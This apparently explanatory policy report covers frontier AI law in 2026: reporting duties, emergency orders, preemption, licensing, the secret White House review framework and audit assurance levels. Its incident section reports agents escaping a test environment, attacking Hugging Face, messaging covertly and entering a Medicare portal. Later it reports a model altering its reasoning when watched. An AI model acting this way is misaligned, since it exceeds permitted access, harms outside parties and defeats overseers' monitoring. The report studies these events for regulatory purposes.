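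The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports.

### Who decides what a framework contains

A weakness of these laws is that developers write the standards the state holds them to. The company in the earlier example broke the law because it had promised a specific test. A competitor that had promised only to "consider appropriate testing" could have skipped the same test legally. The laws therefore give companies a reason to make vague promises.

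A regulator can fix much of this by setting minimum content. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would require an annual review of them. The requirements would have to address each topic the bill lists, including risk thresholds, outside testing, protection of weights, incident response and the decision to use a model internally. They could, for instance, require every framework to name its tests for biological risk and the score at which the developer will hold a model back. The developer would still choose how to meet the requirement.

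Section 4 of the bill sets out what developers must publish and penalizes violations of "this section", but it doesn't require them to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, which come under section 3. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes frameworks as having to conform to those requirements, so the omission looks accidental. A developer facing a fine of $1 million a day would raise it in court, and one added sentence would fix it.

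Requiring minimum content also doesn't guarantee that the content is good. A developer could name a test so easy that no one would fail it, and the regulator would notice only if its staff or an outside assessor understood the test.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power is an order to suspend or restrict a model. The Secretary of Commerce could use it if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that it will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The procedure runs as follows:

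1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery and lapses after at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order and must decide within 30 days of the request.
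4. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lapses after 90 days, and each renewal, for up to another 90 days, needs a fresh finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. A model could be offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second full finding. For up to 45 of those days, no court could review the order except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The hearing is a weak substitute for court review because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, hears the challenge to the Secretary's own order.

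An order could cover training and internal use as well as public release. It would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models that learn in substantial part from its outputs. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would bind the developer, its corporate group and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would probably not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded published weights and ran them alone.

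The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers have reason to want this limit. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the clause's protection depends on the government's stated reason for a restriction. The June directive was an export control measure, and an official who cited espionage could argue that the clause doesn't apply. It is also unclear whether the clause would have prevented the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, since that decision rested on possible sabotage of military systems.

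### Competing proposals

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft. CNA, citing Politico, reports that the draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the order later. The draft has the same damage thresholds as the Act but lists fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to a judge first protects a company better against a politically motivated order. It also takes longer in what is by definition an emergency, though judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

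Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several other plans. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, outlined a SAFE AI Act in July. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, lead a process to test and verify models, and it would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The outline concentrates on testing, while the FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure and emergency powers. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. If Congress passed both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile emergency powers held by two departments.

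### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking skills broke out of their testing environment and into Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

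The second case began in June, when OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it on September 10.

The table gives the deadline each set of rules would have set for a report if the rules had applied and the event had met their definition. The Medicare deadline assumes that OpenAI learned of the access on August 31, the most favorable date for the company.

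| Rules | Hugging Face | Medicare, at the latest | Was September 10 in time for Medicare? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | July 23 | September 3 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | July 23 | September 3 | No |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | July 25 | September 5 | No |
| SB 53 (15 days) | August 4 | September 15 | Only if OpenAI learned of it on or after August 26 |

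SB 53 was the only one of the three American texts in force at the time, and it probably required no report of either event. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report the Hugging Face attack is the clause on deception. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes agents leaving messages on defunct web pages and old wikis to communicate in secret. The clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this evaluation tested hacking. The state would still have to show that the behavior materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

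The FRONTIER Act would more likely have covered both events as losses of control, but the bill doesn't define that phrase. Agents that attack another company during a test have plainly escaped their developer's control in the ordinary sense. An agent that strays into a government website while doing a task for a user is a harder case. The regulator would need to settle the definition early, because a 72-hour deadline leaves little time to argue about it.

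In the EU, the reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2. OpenAI could also have disputed whether the Act covers the unreleased models involved.

All four deadlines start when the developer finds out. OpenAI took at least a week to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and at least a month to notice the Medicare access. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its own break-ins, which happened in April. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have brought these reports forward by at most 12 days. A duty to monitor agents and review their logs promptly could have saved weeks. The FRONTIER Act lets the regulator impose such a duty, because every framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents and the minimum requirements must address that topic.

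A company or foreign government whose systems a model has entered might still not find out, because the bill does not require the developer or Commerce to warn it. Reports under the bill would be confidential, and the yearly summary for Congress, starting by January 2028, would be anonymous.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress has considered several versions for AI, and they have become narrower:

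| Version | What it would stop states from doing | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Regulating AI | 10 years |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulating the development of AI models | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | No end date |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keeping rules less protective than the federal ones | Full text not yet released |

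The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the first proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The administration has also lobbied against state bills. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and the bill died in the state Senate.

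Besides safety laws, the June draft would have overridden California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Software industry groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO labor federation, consumer groups and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the preemption so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

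The industry argues on grounds of cost for one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

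Even if the estimate were right, it would have little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most of those 131 laws alone. The bill preserves state rules on how businesses use AI, the protection of minors and government purchasing. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers gave his own example of a conflict at a December 1 panel, between laws that require age checks and laws that limit storing the data needed for them. The bill would not resolve that conflict.

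Fiefia told the same panel that states acted because Congress had not, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticizing the three-year clause in the June draft, but his objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose preemption never expires. If a new danger appeared in 2029, a state could not add a reporting duty for it, and Congress would have to act again. In the bill's favor, Commerce could update parts of the federal rules without Congress, and a state could no longer exempt a local company by writing a weaker definition.

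Trahan changed her position on November 19, when she released a revised summary with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only less protective state laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to go further and match the strongest state protections.

A federal floor would be easy to apply to California's incident rule, which has a longer deadline and a narrower definition than the federal bill. It would be harder to apply to a state law that was stricter on time but looser on coverage, such as one requiring reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are "more protective". Commerce could decide by regulation or leave it to the courts, but a company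 would need to know before its first incident. The simplest method would be to compare the laws one duty at a time and have the company follow the shorter deadline and the broader definition.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors in November, according to Crowell & Moring, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it under new Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that Democratic leaders hadn't decided whether a special panel or the existing committees would handle AI, and that states may move faster. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

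## Licensing and approval before release

California, New York and the European Union all let a developer release a frontier model without getting approval first. A licensing regime would require that approval and let an authority with doubts refuse it. As Tam notes in *United States*, several bipartisan bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November 2026. China has had an approval system since 2023. In June 2026 the US government kept two American companies' models off the open market for up to 18 days, although the country had no AI licensing law.

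### The parts of a license

A licensing law has to settle seven things. The examples in the table describe an imaginary license for models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

| Part | What the law has to settle | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Which step needs permission | Public release |
| Standard | How safe the model has to be | It gives a novice no more help than a search engine does |
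| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | The developer |
| Evidence | Which tests count and who runs them | Government testers try the model with and without its safeguards |
| Deadline | How long the regulator has, and what happens if it is late | 60 days, after which the developer may go ahead |
| Conditions | What the developer must keep doing | Monitor accounts for suspicious requests |
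| Revocation | What ends the permission and who decides | Someone defeats the safeguards; the regulator decides and a court can review |

How much the regulator can know depends on when a license is required. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the company and its plans. Before internal use, there is a model, but the developer has had little time to study it. The evidence is best just before release, but a license required only then doesn't cover internal use. One of the two OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

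The burden of proof matters most when tests find nothing. If testers spend a month trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon and fail, the model may be safe, or they may have tried too few approaches. A developer that has to prove safety must then do more work before release, whereas the model goes on sale if the regulator has to prove danger.

A deadline can reverse that burden. A regulator with too few staff to meet the deadline will approve most models by default if a late decision counts as approval, and block most of them if it counts as refusal.

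### Licensing a company or approving a model

Aviation uses both kinds of permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design and separately certifies the airlines that carry passengers.

A company license for AI would cover whatever stays the same from one model to the next, such as the protection of weights and the controls on agents inside the company. It suits internal use, because the regulator doesn't have to approve every experiment. But a careful company can still train a dangerous model, and the license would not show whether any particular model is safe.

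Model approval applies to a particular model, but models change much faster than aircraft designs do. Developers retrain them, adjust their filters and connect them to new tools. Developers will put off small safety fixes if every change needs a new approval, but if most changes are exempt, customers will soon be using something quite different from what the regulator tested.

### The June 2026 executive order

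President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". Only a model's hacking ability determines whether the scheme covers it, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside. The scheme works like this:

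1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides where the threshold lies after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
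4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The aim is to let them strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure before the model is widely available.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) are in charge. They must consult the Commerce Department, but the order doesn't mention CAISI, which was already testing models under its own agreements with developers.

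The government's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. If those partners then have exclusive access for another month, the public waits two months. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer the government only a week. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

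The order has a trigger, a type of evidence and a time limit, but it doesn't set a safety standard or let any agency refuse a release. It doesn't specify what would happen if the NSA found that a model could break into power grids. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding, and federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models would attract hackers.

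### Mythos, GPT-5.6 and "de facto licensing"

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. The dates below come mainly from Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* and from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability |
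| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends access |
| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it widely |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the export controls |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
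| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |

OpenAI said it limited the preview at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government influenced which safeguards a model needed, who got it first and when the public could use it. OpenAI had good reason to comply with a request, because Commerce had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier. Export control is also literally a licensing system, since Commerce can forbid a company from exporting without a license.

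The article calls the controls on Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. That is a fair political criticism, but section 3(c) of the order limits only what section 3 authorizes. Commerce acted under export law, so the clause did not prevent it from imposing the controls.

It is less clear whether this is a lasting system. Both cases came before the government had completed the framework the order called for, and nobody has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that the companies had the burdens of a license without the usual protections, such as a published standard or an appeal.

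Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) similarly point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, so the next developer has no written decision to learn from. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

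### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was supposed to set rules for confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has a model, and to determine which partners would get early access.

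Under the order, the threshold for a covered model is classified, but the framework isn't. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the White House had nevertheless decided to show the framework only to companies in the process. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

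Reports differ on who saw the review framework. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies at a meeting on August 4. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts can be true if the White House invited only a few small companies.

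Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense, because otherwise developers could train their models on them and hackers would learn which attacks worry the government. Those reasons don't justify secrecy about how long a review takes, how trade secrets are protected or how to dispute a result.

Pressure to publish the White House AI framework grew in the following weeks. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit on September 3. Six days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition of more than 25 organizations from left and right in writing to the president. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks for publication and for a transparent process from then on. In October, the Federation of American Scientists'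 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith". The framework was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (2026) by Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

It is hard to tell how much the scheme is used. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wouldn't name the participating companies. Google said on September 30 that it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. It first released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, and nothing in AFP's account suggests that officials demanded that limit.

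The administration has since relied more on self-regulation. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a lighter approach than the June order. Officials met the signatories on December 3. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. None of these steps requires the government to approve a model.

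### Proposals for a law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training data on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

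As introduced, though, the bill requires developers to participate but sets no standard their models must meet before release, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, so a true licensing requirement could follow. The two senators' 2023 framework for AI legislation went further, calling for an independent body to license developers.

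Altman also told a Senate committee in 2023 that a new agency should license work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the license away. He wanted models to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves to other computers. By 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing proposal requires developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately. If that is right, OpenAI is asking for less in its blueprint than Altman did in 2023. ARI is promoting a competing plan, so it has reason to judge the others strictly.

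Anthropic's proposal patterns AI testing on aviation. The comparison supports checks before release, but the FAA has decades of crash investigations and well-understood physics to draw on, and AI testers have nothing similar. Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying on the manufacturer. The FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Anthropic's separate draft bill is more cautious about stopping a model, since Commerce would first have to persuade a judge.

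ARI comes closest to a full approval regime. The government would set mandatory standards, and each frontier model would have to pass an evaluation before public release. Models with dangerous capabilities would need adequate safeguards, evaluation results would be public, and the government could restrict or pause a model through a defined procedure. These are minimum conditions for a bill, so they leave open how strict the tests should be and how long a review may take. They also apply to public release, which leaves internal use mostly to general checks on the developer's practices.

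### China's approval system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services for the Chinese public that could shape opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots. They don't cover models that a company uses only internally. Although the approval process is officially called "filing", a company must complete it before it can lawfully launch a covered service, and regulators can delay it.

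The company first tests its model and writes a security assessment, which also describes its training data and keyword filters. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there can test the model themselves and ask for changes before they send the case to the national office. Approved services appear on a public list. The regulator counted 346 such services by the end of March 2025.

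The technical standard that regulators have used since 2024 sets numerical thresholds for the tests. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but may refuse no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The 5% limit is unusual because it penalizes excessive caution.

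These thresholds suit content control better than preventing catastrophes. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but even one correct answer about a biological weapon could be too many. The standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. China's experience therefore shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but not that its tests would find a model capable of attacking a power grid. Li (2026) reported in July in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly wanted a say over frontier releases and over which capabilities should remain restricted.

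| Part | US executive order | Risk Evaluation Act | ARI's conditions | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers | Release outside the company | Release to the public | Offering a service to the public |
| Standard | None | None | Set by government | National standard, mostly on content |
| Burden of proof | Nobody has to prove anything | Developer must cooperate, not prove safety | Developer must pass | Company must pass |
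| Evidence | Classified cyber benchmarks | Government tests, with access to weights and code | Testing before and after release, with public results | Company's assessment and officials' own tests |
| Deadline | Access for up to 30 days | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Conditions | Agreed case by case | Continued participation | Adequate safeguards | Filters, and complaint handling |
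| Revocation | None | Daily fines for not taking part | Defined procedure to restrict or pause | Regulator can suspend the service |

### How many mistakes a test makes

Any approval test makes two kinds of mistake. It passes some dangerous models and it holds back some safe ones. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones:

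- Dangerous models stopped: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- Dangerous models that pass: 10 − 8 = 2
- Safe models held back: 190 × 0.1 = 19

The regulator stops 27 models, but only 8 of them (30%) are dangerous. The test classifies most models correctly, but the share is still low because safe models are much more common. If only 2 of the 200 models were dangerous, the share would drop to about 7%.

| Test | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models held back | Dangerous share of models stopped |
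| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly fails 10% | 8 | 2 | 19 | 30% |
| Weaker: catches 50%, wrongly fails 10% | 5 | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| Stricter pass mark: catches 90%, wrongly fails 30% | 9 | 1 | 57 | 14% |
| Better: catches 90%, wrongly fails 1% | 9 | 1 | 1.9 | 83% |

In the third row, the regulator makes a mediocre test harder to pass, which stops one more dangerous model but also holds back 38 more safe ones. Reducing both errors requires a test that tells dangerous models from safe ones more accurately.

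Giving the 27 stopped models a second test would help their developers more than the public. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, only about 2 safe models would stay blocked. But an average of 1.6 dangerous models would also pass, raising the total number of dangerous models released to 3.6.

Whether the original test is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. If a delay costs the developer of a safe model $50 million, the 19 delays cost $950 million, or about $119 million for each dangerous model stopped. The test would then pay for itself if at least 12% of the dangerous models would otherwise have caused $1 billion in damage each. These numbers are invented, but a legislature that sets up a license is making this kind of estimate, at least implicitly.

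Nobody knows how often tests catch dangerous models, because testers don't have a collection of models already known to be dangerous. Models may also behave differently during tests. In one internal OpenAI benchmark, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But in a study of whether it could evade oversight, Astra began to recognize when researchers were watching and changed its written explanations accordingly. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a model that is better at taking tests rather than a safer one. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

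### Arguments for and against

The main argument for licensing is that fines imposed after release can't undo some harms, such as deaths from an attack. Opponents can answer that most frontier models run on the developer's own servers, where the company can release them in stages and withdraw them if something goes wrong. That answer is partly persuasive for a chatbot, though a week of misuse could still be enough for a major cyberattack. The case for prior approval is strongest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are out.

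A second argument concerns internal use, which outsiders can't observe. The Hugging Face attack shows that an unreleased model can harm other companies. But a regulator that had to approve each internal experiment would in practice be managing the developer's research, so a company license with rules on containment and monitoring seems a better fit than model approval.

Critics reply that the tests are too immature to decide who may sell a product, and the calculation above partly supports them. But a regulator could grant partial approval when a result is unclear. The model could go to vetted users first, as Google did with Argon, and access could widen as evidence comes in. A legal duty to test would also give developers and governments a reason to improve the tests, though the improvements would come too late for a company whose safe model fails in the meantime.

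A license might also protect the companies that already lead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the leading laboratories' safety views were "very genuinely held", but added that these companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Large firms can pay for lawyers and wait a month more easily than small ones can. A threshold based on capability or spending would exempt most small firms, but not a small laboratory that wants to publish the weights of a powerful model. Such a laboratory couldn't meet a condition to monitor users, because it couldn't control who ran the model.

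Delay matters more when competitors are close. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. A 30-day review would use up about a quarter of that lead if the competing model faced no review. Delay can also leave security flaws unfixed. AFP reports that Argon's early testers found a flaw that other advanced models had missed in software used by hospitals around the world. The executive order provides for early access for defenders, which reduces this risk without giving everyone the model at once.

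The hardest objection to answer is that licensing gives officials political leverage. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party early access to a model before an election, or who blocks a company while approving a competitor in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But an official who can delay a product worth billions can pressure its developer without making an explicit threat, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a disagreement over a contract can turn into a security finding.

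Supporters of a statute answer that the leverage already exists, as the events of June showed, and that published criteria, fixed deadlines and court review would limit it. Ramzanali and Lenhart would add a new expert agency to enforce the rules. Much would depend on the statute's wording. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under a statute that already provided for written findings and judicial review, because Congress had defined the risk so broadly.

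## What an independent audit examines

Licenses, disclosure laws and voluntary accords all depend on someone checking what a developer says about itself. People use the words testing, assessment, evaluation and audit loosely for three different kinds of checking.

| Job | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a model | What can the model do? | Can it help a novice make a biological weapon? |
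| Checking compliance | Did the company do what its safety framework promises? | Did it run the promised test and hold back a model that scored too high? |
| Judging adequacy | Does the framework promise enough? | Does the test measure the right skill, and is the cutoff strict enough? |

A good result on one part of an audit proves little about the others. For instance, a model can be harmless even though its developer skipped the tests it promised to run.

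Much of the outside work so far has been model testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that UK AISI alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Whether a test is adequate is harder to judge, because the auditor has to know what a good test looks like. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill.

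### From scope to follow-up

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" for work that covers all three jobs and draws on deep access to non-public information. Suppose a developer claims that its "weights are protected against outside criminals". An audit of that claim might go like this:

1. Scope: the auditor and the developer agree which weights the claim covers. Developers keep many versions, including saved copies from training and variants in a customer's data center. An audit of the flagship model alone could miss the copy that is easiest to steal.
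2. Standard: "protected" is too vague to test, so they borrow the part of RAND's SL3 that covers criminal groups, with a budget of $1 million per operation.
3. Access: the developer hands over network plans, access lists and logs, and lets the auditor interview staff and attack the system.
4. Evidence: the auditor compares the documents with what it finds for itself.
5. Tests: hired hackers try to break in and copy a dummy file as large as the weights.
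6. Findings: the developer can correct factual errors but cannot rewrite the conclusions.
7. Report: the auditor states the scope, the confidence level and the assumptions. The public may get a redacted version, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full one.
8. Follow-up: the developer fixes what the auditor found, and the auditor tests again. The conclusion lapses if the developer moves the weights to a new storage system.

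| Evidence | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for copies of the weights | The auditor finds the same 12 copies that the developer listed | It finds a thirteenth on a research server |
| Access list | Everyone on it needs access for current work | Former employees' accounts still work |
| Attack test | The hackers fail and set off alarms | They copy the dummy file and nobody notices |
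| Logs | Security staff investigated each unusual transfer | Three months of logs are missing |
| Interviews | Engineers describe the written procedure | Engineers say they bypass it to save time |

A single theft of the dummy file would refute the claim. How much failed attempts support it depends on the hackers' skill, time and budget, so a failed two-week attempt costing $50,000 is little evidence that a gang with $1 million would also fail.

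Even a clean audit would not show whether the developer's security goals are high enough. If the model is so good at hacking that foreign intelligence agencies want a copy, protecting it only against criminals is not enough.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can reach the same favorable conclusion after three weeks with an API or three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

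| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information about that system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models |
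| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; compute records; safety documents; interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
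| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion from a three-week evaluation would be "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2 the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get.

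The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. With what it calls very high uncertainty, the paper estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. A developer large enough to need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so three AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would add at most 0.3% to that spending.

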